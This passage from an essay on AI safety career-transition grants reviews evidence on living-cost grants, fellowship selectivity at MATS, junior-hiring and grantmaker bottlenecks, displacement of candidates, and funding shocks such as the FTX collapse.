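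Grants also cost much less per additional teacher when they go only to the neediest applicants. For every 100 people in the neediest tenth who are offered an extra $600 grant, about 72 join and keep the money, and 11 of them join because of it, so each additional teacher costs about $3,800. If Teach For America offered $600 to every applicant and only the neediest tenth responded, each additional teacher would cost about $39,000, because nearly all the money would go to people who would have joined anyway. Coffman and colleagues estimate that with loans the cost for the neediest tenth is $186 in interest, assuming that everyone repays.

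The survey also asked what people did instead of teaching. The extra money drew applicants away from private-sector jobs that paid about $42,700 a year, compared with $43,300 at Teach For America, so they weren't giving up higher pay to teach. Roughly half of the effect remained two years later, when recruits had completed their commitment. These findings are less certain than the main result because only 38.5% of applicants answered the survey, and those from the last two years were asked what they expected to be doing.

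### Founders with something to fall back on

Unlike new teachers, people who start a company don't know in advance what they will earn, so studies of founders are better evidence about fear of failure. In Canada, Gottlieb and colleagues found that longer job protection during maternity leave led more mothers to start businesses. They compared mothers who gave birth just before and just after a cutoff date, much as other studies compare applicants who scored just below and just above a cutoff.

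Longer leave gave the mothers time as well as a job to return to. According to UVA Darden, the business school where one of the researchers teaches, the team expected mothers to use the extra months to consider starting a business, even with a new baby at home. But the effect was concentrated where a failed business would reduce later pay the most, so the job protection probably mattered too. The study covers only women who had just had a child, and their reasons for wanting a different working life may not apply to other people.

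*Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?*, by Johan Hombert, Antoinette Schoar, David Sraer and David Thesmar (2020), studies a French reform that let unemployed people start a business without losing their right to benefits if it failed. The paper compares industries where new firms usually start very small, which the reform should affect most, with other industries. The number of people starting firms rose more in the industries where new firms usually start very small.

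The people whom the old French rules had kept from starting firms were not noticeably worse founders than those who had gone ahead without a safety net. Firms started after the reform were smaller at first, but they survived, grew and produced about as well as those started before it, and their founders had similar backgrounds and expectations. The economy gained less than the number of new firms suggests, however, because established firms lost almost as many jobs as the new ones created.

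Erik Hurst and Annamaria Lusardi (2004) found in *Liquidity Constraints, Household Wealth, and Entrepreneurship* that wealth made almost no difference to an American household's chance of starting a business, except among the richest 5%. This is a reason to doubt that a lack of savings holds many founders back. If it did, households with moderate savings should start businesses more often than those with very little.

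This comparison is less direct than the Canadian and French ones, because nobody assigned the wealth at random. Households with more savings often have better jobs to give up, which could hide some of the benefit of cash. Still, the finding is consistent with the Teach For America experiment, where nine-tenths of applicants did not respond to more money. It also fits the Canadian and French results, since people can have enough cash to begin and still fear what happens if they fail. Many small businesses need little capital, and a founder can often earn something from the first month.

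### Fellowships for young scientists

Like AI safety fellowships, fellowships in science pay people to do research before they have a permanent post. *The Impact of NIH Postdoctoral Training Grants on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) compared applicants on either side of the funding line, using applications from 1980 to 2000 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's funder of medical research. Winners published about one more paper over the next five years, an increase of around 20%. The applicants had already completed or nearly completed a doctorate, so the study measures how much more research people already in science produced, not how many people the money brought in.

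The Lucille P. Markey Charitable Trust committed much more to each person, giving young biomedical researchers up to seven years of flexible funding. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Markey Scholars Program* (2006) compared 113 winners with unsuccessful candidates, 63 of them top-ranked and 64 others it called competitive.

| Outcome | Markey Scholars | Top-ranked candidates | Competitive candidates |
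|---|---|---|---|
| Working in academia | 77% | 87% | 77% |
| Tenured, among those in academia | 100% | 63% | 57% |
| Median number of papers over 14 years | 36 | 30 | 34 |
| Major NIH research grants (R01s) | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Years from faculty post to first R01 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Scholars in academia reached tenure in 5.4 years on average, compared with 7.1 and 7.8 years in the other groups. They also worked at leading universities more often, but the size of the gap is unclear. The evaluation puts 60% of Scholars at such universities, while its figure for top-ranked academics is 24% in the table and 34% in the text.

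The first row of the table is more relevant to a funder that wants to bring people into a field, and the Scholars did no better than the others on that measure. Some of those outside academia were still doing research at institutes or biotechnology companies, so the row does not count everyone who stayed in science. The evaluation was also limited to people with records that could be found, and candidates who had left science altogether may have been harder to trace.

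Even the winners' faster careers are hard to attribute to the award, because the trust had chosen the candidates it thought best and the evaluation did not limit its comparison to people near the selection cutoff. One Scholar said that the winners "would have done fine regardless". The other candidates also had funding. Two-thirds of the top-ranked group among them had support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute or private foundations, and 90% said that they had not cut their training short for lack of funds. The evaluation therefore compares a generous award with ordinary funding, while a study of career grants would need a comparison group with no funding at all.

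In interviews 10 to 12 years later, very few Scholars said they had changed direction because of the award, but many said it gave them the confidence to try riskier research. Besides covering living costs, the award often let Scholars pay for their own supplies, and the trust negotiated with universities to limit their teaching and administration. A grant that covers only living costs may have less effect on a person's research.

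### Which results carry over to AI safety

The Teach For America result applies most directly to people who already have a fellowship or job offer but cannot pay for the months before it starts. Someone who needs a deposit for a flat before taking up a place is in nearly the same position as a new teacher before the school year. The sum can be small, and a loan may work as well as a grant. The experiment also suggests checking whether an award covers the whole shortfall, since some people do not join if they are still a few hundred dollars short.

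Unlike the teachers, Joanna has no promise of a job when she resigns, and she needs $12,000 more than she has, twenty times the $600 in the experiment. A larger grant could have a larger effect on her, but nobody can estimate that effect by scaling up the teachers' response. Her risk is closer to a founder's, and the Canadian and French results suggest that reducing that risk would persuade some people to try. In both countries, though, the policies protected people after an attempt failed. A career grant pays for the attempt itself, so it offers similar protection only if some of the money is left for the return to ordinary work.

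Founders also create their own jobs, while most people entering AI safety need an employer to hire them, which limits how far any of these results can carry over. When an organisation has one post and 20 good candidates, a grant that produces another does not increase the number of people employed. The field gains only if the new candidate is better than the person who would otherwise have been hired. The French reform had the same problem on a much larger scale, as new firms mostly displaced jobs elsewhere. Grants should add more where organisations struggle to fill posts, or where the recipient can start something new.

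Money can affect whether people start a job even when they are strongly motivated. Teach For America's applicants were committed, and it accepted only 12 to 15% of them. Most of those who asked for financial help had already said yes to the job, but the neediest were still more likely to start when they had another $600. Motivation helps to explain why so many of the others started without extra money, and AI safety funders should expect the same from applicants who have savings or family support.

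The comparison with teachers is weaker on pay, because the teachers gave up almost none, while some people entering AI safety take a lasting pay cut. The student-debt studies are more useful here. They suggest that newcomers with large loan repayments will lean towards the better-paid parts of the field, or stay out of it, even if they prefer the lower-paid work.

The French finding that extra founders were no worse than earlier ones is encouraging, but it needs the most caution when applied to AI safety. A founder with a bad idea finds out fairly soon because the firm runs out of customers, while an independent researcher can continue with one for as long as funders keep paying. The quality of extra entrants to AI safety therefore depends much more on how well funders choose and on whether anyone experienced looks at the work.

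## Where entry gets stuck: money, mentors, jobs and grantmakers

AI safety organisations often report that they cannot find people to hire, even though many newcomers to the field cannot find jobs. *New talent is coming to AI safety* points out that organisations receive hundreds of applications for a post and still leave it empty for months. This can happen if the applicants are not the people the organisations want.

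How much a career grant helps depends on where people get stuck. Suppose 1,000 people want to enter AI safety this year, and 400 of them can afford the months without a salary. Fellowships have 100 places, and organisations have 30 posts for beginners. If a funder paid everyone's living costs, all 1,000 would compete for those places and posts. The organisations might hire better candidates, but they would still hire only 30. A limit is binding if relaxing it alone would let more people through, and here only the number of posts is binding.

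Someone entering AI safety first has to cover their living costs for some months without a salary, then win a fellowship place, which depends on a mentor having time. After that, they need a junior post at an organisation with senior staff to supervise them. Grantmakers affect every stage by deciding which people, programmes and organisations receive money.

### The cost of applying

Applying for a fellowship is unpaid work. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the pseudonymous applicant yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on one MATS application: 4 on the general form, 13 on questions for particular research groups, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test. Five applications of that length would take Joanna, the software engineer with six months of savings, almost three weeks of full-time work, during which her living costs would be about $1,900.

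Some people can't find the money that funders offer. Three of the people interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had won a career transition grant or a paid fellowship. One who had changed careers thought the grants were a good idea but found them opaque and hard to navigate from outside.

### When MATS ran short of money

MATS admitted 63 of its 429 applicants, or 15%, in the winter of 2023–24. The rate varied from 2.6% to 33% depending on the mentor. MATS could not afford as many participants as its mentors wanted, so its managers gave places to the mentors for whom an additional participant would be most useful. An experienced mentor might receive four participants before a newer mentor received one.

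MATS hired a company to test applicants' programming, but because of the shortage it could pay for tests for only 20 to 32% of each mentor's applicants. Fifteen people took part in a preliminary training phase without a stipend because MATS had no money for one. It had already cut its hourly stipend by a quarter, which paid for about 18 more places.

With more money, MATS would soon have been limited by its mentors' time. In its survey, 95% of mentors said that time spent on an additional participant would slow their own projects. Participants reported communicating with their mentors for an average of three hours a week, so an extra person would take about 30 hours of a mentor's time over the ten-week research phase. Mentors had still asked for more participants than they got, which suggests that they thought some additional participants were worth the time. These figures come from MATS,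 which seeks donations and so has a reason to emphasise a lack of money, but it also published the evidence that money was not its only limit.

Money soon became less of a problem. When MATS was preparing its summer 2024 programme, Ryan Kidd said funding did not limit its plans. MATS needed mentors for AI governance. It had approached 25 researchers in governance, policy and national security, and only seven expressed interest.

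### How selective fellowships have become

MATS admitted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications. In summer 2025 it admitted 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application. The table's numbers of fellows and mentors come from MATS's *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*. The latest admission rate comes from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of application data.

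| MATS programme | Share of applicants admitted | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 15% | 63 | about 20 |
| Summer 2025 | 4.3% | 98 | 57 |
| Summer 2026 | 5.7% | 120 | 100 |

Between winter 2023–24 and summer 2026, the number of places nearly doubled, but the number of applicants rose fivefold, to 2,203. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 26% of these applicants had applied to an earlier programme.

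The number of mentors grew faster than the number of fellows, from about one mentor for every three fellows to almost one for each fellow. This does not prove that mentors have time to spare, because several may supervise the same person. But MATS had 115 prospective mentors for summer 2025 and accepted only 27% of those who applied for the following winter. Many people are therefore willing to mentor, but too few of them meet MATS's standards.

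MATS had 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, and 804 reached the final stage, where mentors assessed them. Mentors ranked 189 of these. MATS offered places to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list, although at least one mentor had considered each of them good enough to rank. Offers went to 3.8% of applicants interested in policy and strategy and 6.4% of those interested in empirical research, though people could choose more than one track.

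*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of what organisations had published about hiring, reports that many research fellowships admit fewer than 3% of applicants. If every programme admitted 3%, the roughly 2,300 places expected in 2026 would attract about 77,000 applications. Many people must therefore be applying to several programmes.

Someone who applied to ten such programmes, each with a 3% acceptance rate, would have about a 26% chance of at least one offer if each decision were independent, so a 3% rate does not mean that 97% of people never get in. But programmes often want similar people, so most applicants have a lower chance than this and a few have a much higher one.

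Some programmes are easier to enter, such as SPAR, a remote research programme that accepted about 18% of applicants in one round, according to yeedrag. SPAR allows part-time work but does not offer stipends, so it suits people who have time for it alongside a job.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that a few fellowships have unfilled places, including several governance programmes that received plenty of applications. It suggests that these programmes may have struggled to find applicants who met their basic requirements. If so, paying living costs would help only if it brought in different applicants or gave the existing ones time to meet those requirements.

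A rejection can also be a matter of luck. MATS (2026), a wider unsigned analysis, compared fellows' applications with how mentors later rated the fellows. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. These figures cover only admitted applicants, so applications may be better at separating strong and weak candidates in the whole pool. Even so, the figures suggest that mentors would have rated some rejected applicants above some of those admitted.

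yeedrag had first received a rejection from every SPAR project. Two mentors who had held interviews with yeedrag then got in touch, surprised by the result, and it turned out that someone had misunderstood the selection process. yeedrag got a place. Most rejected applicants have no such mentor to ask. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, complains that many programmes send people who narrowly missed a place the same letter as everyone else.

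### Fewer junior posts than fellows

The number of jobs has probably not kept up with the number of fellows. McAleese's estimates imply that the field grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. Another year at that rate would add 440 jobs to his total, or 1,200 if the field already has 3,000 people. Both figures are well below the number of fellowships expected in 2026, and some of the new jobs require more experience than a fellowship gives.

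80,000 Hours advertised more than 300 AI safety roles in 2025. If a typical post stayed open for three months, that would mean about 1,200 a year, though its job board does not list every vacancy. Some fellows are not looking for work because they are students or are taking a second fellowship. Based on these rough figures, some fellows who want a job in AI safety probably won't get one soon.

Junior posts are scarce partly because there are too few senior people to supervise juniors. Suppose an organisation has four senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors. Once it employs twelve juniors, it cannot add another without overloading someone, even if it has the money. Hiring a fifth senior researcher would let it take three more.

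John Teichman of MATS heard much the same in interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last three months of 2025. Organisations had little time to train people, so they wanted researchers who could set their own direction and contribute straight away. Some larger organisations could supervise more people, but internal limits on staff numbers kept them from hiring.

Employers with little time for supervision also worry more about hiring the wrong person. Teichman found that they relied most on having worked with a candidate, or on a strong recommendation from someone whose judgement they trusted. A fellowship lets them see how someone works, but three months was often too short to tell who could work independently and who needed close supervision to do well. Some organisations wanted four-week trials instead, which would let them assess four or five times as many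 people but produce less research.

AI tools may further reduce the demand for beginners. Teichman's interviewees said that experienced engineers notice when AI-generated code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept it and create work for others. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. A grant for six months of coding practice is less useful if employers increasingly want people with the judgement to check AI-written code.

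BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* draws on conversations with more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications. The managers struggled most to find people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about the risks from AI. Candidates could show they were able to lead work through either years in another profession or a few impressive projects. That leaves a route for people like Joanna, though a project that proves she can work independently is harder to produce than one that proves she has learned the material.

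The 38 leaders whom 80,000 Hours surveyed in 2025 had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. They also said that a few years of experience and a short course can be enough for roles outside technical research. In those roles, a newcomer may already have the missing skill from an earlier career. In technical research, organisations seem most in need of people who can supervise others.

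Policy jobs have requirements that study alone cannot meet. Teichman found that many technically strong candidates did not understand how government institutions work, and that much of this knowledge comes only from working in them. Some posts also require citizenship, a security clearance, or a move to Washington or Brussels. Funding can cover an internship or a move but doesn't affect who is eligible for a clearance.

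### Are the suitable people missing, or do employers miss them?

Employers may already be getting applications from some of the people they say they cannot find. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, three organisations reported difficulty judging experience from outside the field. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values, such as which events a candidate had attended, that tested familiarity with the AI safety community. Someone with 15 years in government could be able to do the job and still fail these questions.

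But such people are hard to recognise. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations careers did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone whose background seemed less suitable did very well. Others reported CVs tailored too closely to the job description to be genuine. Some applicants could not discuss the experience listed on their own CVs.

Organisations also leave some posts empty out of caution. Several professionals had heard employers say they would rather do this than hire the wrong person. This can make sense if a bad hire would take up what little supervision the organisation has. It is harder to justify if the organisation believes that dangerous AI could arrive within a few years, because each month a post stays empty then matters more.

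Most people who describe a talent shortage stand to gain from the claim. MATS and BlueDot train newcomers, and Teichman's report ends by inviting donations to MATS. 80,000 Hours gives career advice and wants people to apply. Austin Chen, of the funding platform Manifund, wrote in June 2026 that hiring good people was already the top problem for most AI safety organisations and that more funding would make it worse. He gave no data and was recruiting people for a new incubator at the time. The professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety* have the opposite interest, since many had failed to get jobs and would prefer to think that employers had overlooked them.

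These accounts are also less independent than they look. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* draws heavily on Kidd, MATS and staff at Coefficient Giving, and its author, who had been in the field for four months, warns that this could bias it. The shortage of senior technical researchers is the best supported, because hiring managers described it similarly to both Teichman and BlueDot. There is much less evidence on governance. Teichman interviewed fewer people in that area, and the overview found almost no public information about what governance employers need.

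### Too few people to give the money away

The same shortage of experienced staff affects funders. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance and policy grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, argued in May 2026 that AI safety funding was held up because very few people could assess projects. A new grantmaker there would probably distribute more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hired one fewer person, he wrote, that money would usually go unspent for another year. The organization often hired fewer people in a round than it had planned.

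Muehlhauser was advertising these jobs, so he had a reason to make them sound important. But other evidence suggests that there are few grantmakers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker's estimate that 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says that several other major funders feel short of staff. Its author discloses that they used to work for Coefficient Giving and that it is 80,000 Hours' main funder.

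One reader of Muehlhauser's advertisement, who had sometimes assessed applications for another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was not convinced and named five established organisations that could each use another $10 million. That fund hires people for a month or two and moves millions of dollars on the basis of fairly simple judgements. The reader argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, unless the method doesn't work, in which case the fund may be doing harm.

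Muehlhauser replied that an organisation can have room for more money because it wants other funders so that it doesn't depend on Coefficient Giving, because its next project is worthwhile but falls below Coefficient Giving's standard, or because the project is waiting for staff to review it. Only the last reason is plainly a shortage of grantmakers. The exchange therefore supports a narrower claim than the advertisement does, namely that limited staff time delays some grants and prevents some new projects, but need not delay every large grant to a familiar organisation.

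New grantmakers need supervision too. Muehlhauser said that people straight out of university had done well in general roles, but Coefficient Giving could hire only so many of them before it needed more managers. Another reader noted that the people he gave as examples had all studied at Harvard or Oxford. Funders are still adding staff. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled over the same period.

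Slow grant decisions can change who enters the field, since people with savings can wait longer for an answer. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and needed money to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and she thought the grant would probably not have happened if her team had been slower or had fewer staff.

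### Do living costs still hold people back?

In 2017, donors gave a total of around $9 million to AI safety. By 2025, Coefficient Giving alone was giving more than $400 million, and it planned to spend more than $1 billion in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. Muehlhauser similarly expected to move about $1 billion from Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main funding partner. Coefficient Giving supplied the 2025 figure privately and had not published it by August 2026. The later figures cover only one funder, so they understate the growth in the field's total funding.

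A $30,000 grant for living costs for each of 2,300 people would cost $69 million, less than 7% of what Coefficient Giving plans to spend in 2026. The field can therefore afford to pay many more people's living costs than it could in the winter when MATS ran short of money.

Small grants to individuals take a lot of work for each dollar. A grantmaker giving away $30 million a year in grants of $30,000 would have to approve 1,000 of them, or about four every working day. The same person could give the money to organisations much faster. Funding a fellowship is a compromise, since one decision can cover the living costs of 100 people whom somebody else selects.

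Coefficient Giving has also chosen to spend more staff time finding founders for projects it wants to see, and closed an open call for proposals to make room for this. A project that employs 20 people may well deserve more of a grantmaker's time than one person's rent. But this means that even when funders have plenty of money, individuals can miss out on grants because there is nobody to read their applications.

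Living costs may matter most for the people employers find hardest to recruit, such as experienced managers with children to support. If these costs keep such a person out of the field, covering them could fill a post that would otherwise stay empty. For a junior researcher in a crowded area, funding may let them try to enter the field without changing how many people it employs.

Some experienced people may need a grant only because organisations hire poorly. If organisations recognised their skills and hired them directly, they could move from one salary to the next without months of unpaid study.

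### What one more candidate adds

Displacement occurs when someone a funder helps takes a place that another person would have taken. If Joanna gets a job because a grant let her keep applying, the funder can count her as a success, but the field gains only to the extent that she is better than the person she displaces.

The size of that gain depends on how many people are already competing. Suppose candidates' abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and an employer always picks the best. With n candidates, the average score of the person hired is:

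100 × n / (n + 1)

Adding a 21st candidate to a pool of 20 raises the hire's expected score from 95.2 to 95.5, a gain of about 0.2 points before rounding. Adding a third candidate to a pool of two raises it from 66.7 to 75, a gain of 8.3 points, which is almost 40 times as large. If there are no suitable candidates, funding one adds a whole worker.

Employers do not always pick the best candidate, which reduces the benefit of a larger pool. If they chose at random, an average extra candidate would not improve the hire. A larger pool also takes more of their time. *New talent is coming to AI safety* gives the example of 500 people who each spend four hours applying for one post. Together they spend 2,000 hours, and those who do not get the job account for 1,996 of them. Paying more people to compete for such a post mostly adds to the unpaid time spent on applications.

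The effect on the field also depends on what the displaced person does next. Suppose Joanna gets a post that would have gone to Sam. If Sam finds an AI safety job that would otherwise have stayed empty, the field gains a worker. If he takes a job from Priya, the effect depends on what she does next. If he returns to ordinary software work, the field has only replaced one person with another. Simple replacement is more likely when all three have the same training and there are few other posts.

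Displacement can happen at fellowships as well. When MATS has 120 places, helping one more person apply does not increase the number of fellows. That takes money for another place and a mentor with time. But the extra fellow may later take a job that someone else would have gotten, so counting fellows can overstate what the money added.

The number of jobs may still rise, because a larger group of good candidates could persuade employers to create more, and Coefficient Giving has enough money to fund new organisations. But this takes longer than a typical career grant lasts, and new organisations need senior people to lead them. The fixed number of jobs therefore matters most for junior researchers who need work soon, and least for people whose skills employers struggle to find.

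### People who create new work

Some newcomers start an organisation or work independently instead of competing for an existing post. Marius Hobbhahn, who now employs other people at Apollo, said that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", and MATS quotes him in its call for applicants. If he is right, his place at MATS led to new jobs for other people.

MATS reports that its 527 alumni have founded more than 30 initiatives. If each employed five people, that would be 150 jobs, or more than one for every four alumni. The real number could be higher or lower, since an initiative may be a single person or an organisation with dozens of staff. Some of the founders would also have started something without MATS. Still, a few successful founders could create enough jobs to offset a good deal of displacement among the others.

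In late 2025, Coefficient Giving advertised for a recruiter to look for founders. It said that it and other funders did not receive promising applications for most of the work they wanted done. Its examples included policy work in neglected countries and tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour after release. A newcomer who can start one of these projects is much less likely to displace anyone, but many of the projects need expertise that a beginner lacks. Coefficient Giving also had reason to stress the gaps, because it was recruiting someone to help fill them.

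The number of missing projects also does not show that the field is short of founders. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence of a shortage and said there might be enough potential founders but too little support for them. Some people start projects because they cannot get a job. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, five professionals had turned to building something independently after spending substantial time on the usual routes, and three more were exploring it. One interviewee worried that this would leave the field with many disconnected efforts while existing projects needed help to grow.

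Independent researchers can also do work that no organisation would have done, and they do not have to wait for a vacancy. But reviewing their results still takes time from the same experienced people who mentor fellows. A career grant can give a founder time to plan an organisation, but they will usually need a second, much larger grant before they can employ anyone.

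## Grants that pay an individual's living costs

In June 2018, Open Philanthropy (later renamed Coefficient Giving) gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) $150,000 to help people retrain for AI safety (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*, 2018). Open Philanthropy said MIRI planned to pay stipends to programmers and other technically skilled people for three to six months each, with some structure and guidance. MIRI believed this would make it easier for them to leave their jobs. If each person spent $3,000 a month, as Joanna did, the grant would have supported only eight people for six months.

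The retraining money was one part of a large hiring push. In September, MIRI (2018) also reported invite-only workshops for engineers, a summer programme with more than 170 applications for 30 places, and a ten-week internship for six people. The retraining grants had no formal application process. Buck Shlegeris, a software engineer who had just joined MIRI's research staff, was choosing the recipients and had made two grants so far. Anyone interested could email him.

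The number later rose to three. Buck Shlegeris had come across all three while recruiting for MIRI. Two had finished by then, and both had reproduced several papers in deep reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding it for good results. One then got a job in AI safety, and the other took a data science job and hoped to work on safety at some point. Three people are too few to estimate a success rate, and MIRI had probably picked people who were likely to do well anyway.

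The project was mainly for people who were already fairly sure they wanted to work on AI safety and needed the skills. Shlegeris was not looking for people who liked machine learning and might take up safety if it interested them. He thought he might make an exception for someone who doubted the case for AI safety but wanted to spend a few months engaging with the arguments.

### Open applications

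The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations and had part-time managers decide how to spend them. Anyone could apply for a grant, at first during application rounds. In February 2019, *Major Donation* announced a gift that had more than doubled the fund's money to about $1.2 million, more than all its previous grants combined.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) lists thirteen grants totaling $415,697. One gave Stag Lynn $23,000 to spend a year improving his programming and studying subjects such as theoretical neuroscience and game theory. Alex Zhu, the manager who recommended the grant, thought Lynn would contribute more this way than by finishing his undergraduate degree or taking a full-time job. Zhu was not yet sure which projects Lynn would pursue, but one possibility was working as an unpaid assistant to somebody busy and productive.

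Lynn's grant came to about $1,900 a month. Joanna would have spent the whole grant in less than eight months. In the same round, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel received $30,000 for roughly a year and a half of independent mathematical research, or about $1,700 a month. Sums like these suit students and people who live cheaply but are of little use to someone with a mortgage.

Sören Mindermann already had a PhD stipend of £15,000 a year at Oxford when he asked the fund to roughly double it, saying he was losing time to comparing prices, slow travel and waiting for health care. He received $36,982, which the fund expected to last about two years. A grant like this may well produce more research, but it doesn't bring anyone new into the field.

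The open form let strangers apply, though people the managers knew still had an advantage. Zhu recommended four of the thirteen grants and disclosed personal ties to the people behind three of them. Lynn was living with him at the time, so the fund also published a favourable opinion of Lynn from another manager, Oliver Habryka.

*You can now apply to EA Funds anytime* later announced that the fund was accepting applications at any time and considering grants from $1,000 to $500,000. Applications rose from 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. The purposes of the grants also became more varied. One person received $14,488 (about $2,400 a month) for six months of study before joining the British civil service, while another received $110,000 (about $9,200 a month) for a year of technical study. The monthly amounts differ partly because the fund considered what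 each person could earn in industry when it set pay.

Another grantee received $12,000 for two months of living costs while waiting to join an American think tank. Few grants cover a waiting period so explicitly. The grantee already had a job lined up, so the fund knew when they would stop needing support.

Open Philanthropy ran a separate scheme called the early-career funding program. By September 2025, it had renamed the scheme and explicitly opened it to people later in their careers. An experienced manager could easily have concluded from the old name that they were ineligible, although the scheme had already paid for Cecil Abungu, a constitutional lawyer, to move into AI governance. From 2022 to 2024, Open Philanthropy gave individuals $6,725,013 for career development and transitions, or about $2.2 million a year. The total includes money for degrees and for careers in other areas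 such as biosecurity, so career changers in AI safety received less.

### When the money ran short

Grant funding grew very quickly in 2022 and then shrank. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched a philanthropic fund, the Future Fund, that February. According to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*, the fund planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year and had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June. AI safety was one of several areas it supported.

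FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the Future Fund's staff resigned the same day. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), summarising a Reuters report, describes researchers who never received promised money and others who were trying to repay grants before a court could order them to. Financial Advisor's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* reports that about $90 million in promised grants would never arrive, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter.

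Open Philanthropy invited the stranded grantees to apply for replacement funding. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, it promised to consider the value of stability but otherwise to judge applications by its usual standards, which it expected to become stricter, and it warned that a sizeable fraction of applicants might get nothing. To save time, it asked people to attach what they had already sent to the Future Fund. It eventually gave $753,162 to support career transitions for individuals who had lost their funding, enough for about 25 grants of $30,000. Organisations that lost money received separate grants.

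The shortage also affected people who had never dealt with FTX. At the end of 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for making a grant to a level that would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. In July 2023, it had about $993,000 left and had recently been spending around $1 million a month, so it put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the applications that met the new standard.

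Open Philanthropy supplied 40% of the fund's money in 2022. In 2023, it replaced its guaranteed contribution with a temporary offer to add $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. The change was partly meant to make the fund more independent. Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager who writes as Linch (2023), wrote that the fund wanted to spend $6.2 million over the next six months, including its share of running costs. It expected $700,000 in donations, which the matching would turn into $2.1 million, leaving it $4.1 million short.

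Matching made the fund's income more sensitive to donors' willingness to give. While the offer lasted, each dollar a donor withheld cost the fund three. Matching also helped the fund recover quickly once donors responded. By mid-September, $1.1 million in new donations had become $3.3 million with matching, and according to *EA Funds organisational update* (Caleb, 2023), donors had used up the whole match by 21 December.

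*What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* reported that the fund was receiving unusually many applications, of unusually high quality, while donations were unusually low. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, wanted to fund between a third and a half of the projects in one batch, far more than the fund could afford. Both statements come from appeals for donations, so their writers had a reason to praise the applicants. But if the statements are roughly right, the fund rejected some proposals in 2023 that it would have funded a year and a half earlier. A rejection is therefore weaker evidence about an applicant when donations are low.

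Zhang thought that the FTX crash explained much of the fall in donations, and that weak technology shares and cryptocurrency prices explained some of the rest. If donors' wealth depends on the technology industry, grants may be scarcest when technology companies are hiring the fewest engineers. People like Joanna would then find it harder to enter AI safety and harder to return to engineering at the same time.

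A source of grants can also disappear because the people who run it want to stop. In *Closing the LTFF*, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund said they had decided to step back and were closing the fund because donors had trusted them personally to spend the money. Some of them planned to continue making grants part-time elsewhere. The closure was gradual, and Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* still assigned the fund a share of donations that arrived before October 2026. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time team. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* presents this as the main lesson from a sister fund's success. A full-time team should be less likely to leave, though the new fund still needs donors.

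### What a funding gap does to a grantee

Suppose Joanna resigns with $18,000 in savings and a funder's promise of another $18,000 in six monthly payments. She expects the money to last twelve months. The funder collapses after two payments. She has lived on those payments, so she still has all her savings, but they will last six more months instead of the ten she was counting on.

She may also have to repay the $6,000 she received, and setting that aside would leave her enough to live on for four months. Receiving the whole grant on the first day would have protected her from the missed payments but not from the risk of repayment. She would have $30,000 after two months, but reserving $18,000 for repayment would again leave her enough for four months. In both cases, she is no better off than if she had lived on her savings from the start, and without the promise of a grant she might have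 kept her job.

Grantees can be unsure for years whether they will have to return the money, because a bankrupt company's administrators can sometimes demand back what it gave away before it failed (a clawback). When a reader of Open Philanthropy's call for applications asked whether it had considered guaranteeing grantees against clawbacks, a staff member replied that it did not expect to offer this. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, the deadline for claims passed in November 2024, two years after FTX collapsed. Most grantees who had not already faced a court claim or agreed to an extension were then probably safe. Someone who had set aside half of a $30,000 grant for those two years would have had only $15,000 of it to live on during the career change it was meant to fund.

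Delays cause similar harm, but more gradually. The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time was 29 days in the sixteen months to April 2023. During the shortage that followed, someone who had applied at the end of April emailed twice over four months without a reply, and a fund manager later apologised. Over four months, Joanna would spend $12,000 on living costs, which is two-thirds of her savings.

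People who need a second grant risk a gap in funding even if their first funder pays everything it promised. Many of the applications waiting in 2023 came from MATS participants who wanted to continue the research they had started there. Habryka considered these applications better than usual and highly time-sensitive. A researcher who has to take another job while waiting may lose contact with a mentor and collaborators, and getting the grant three months later does not restore that contact.

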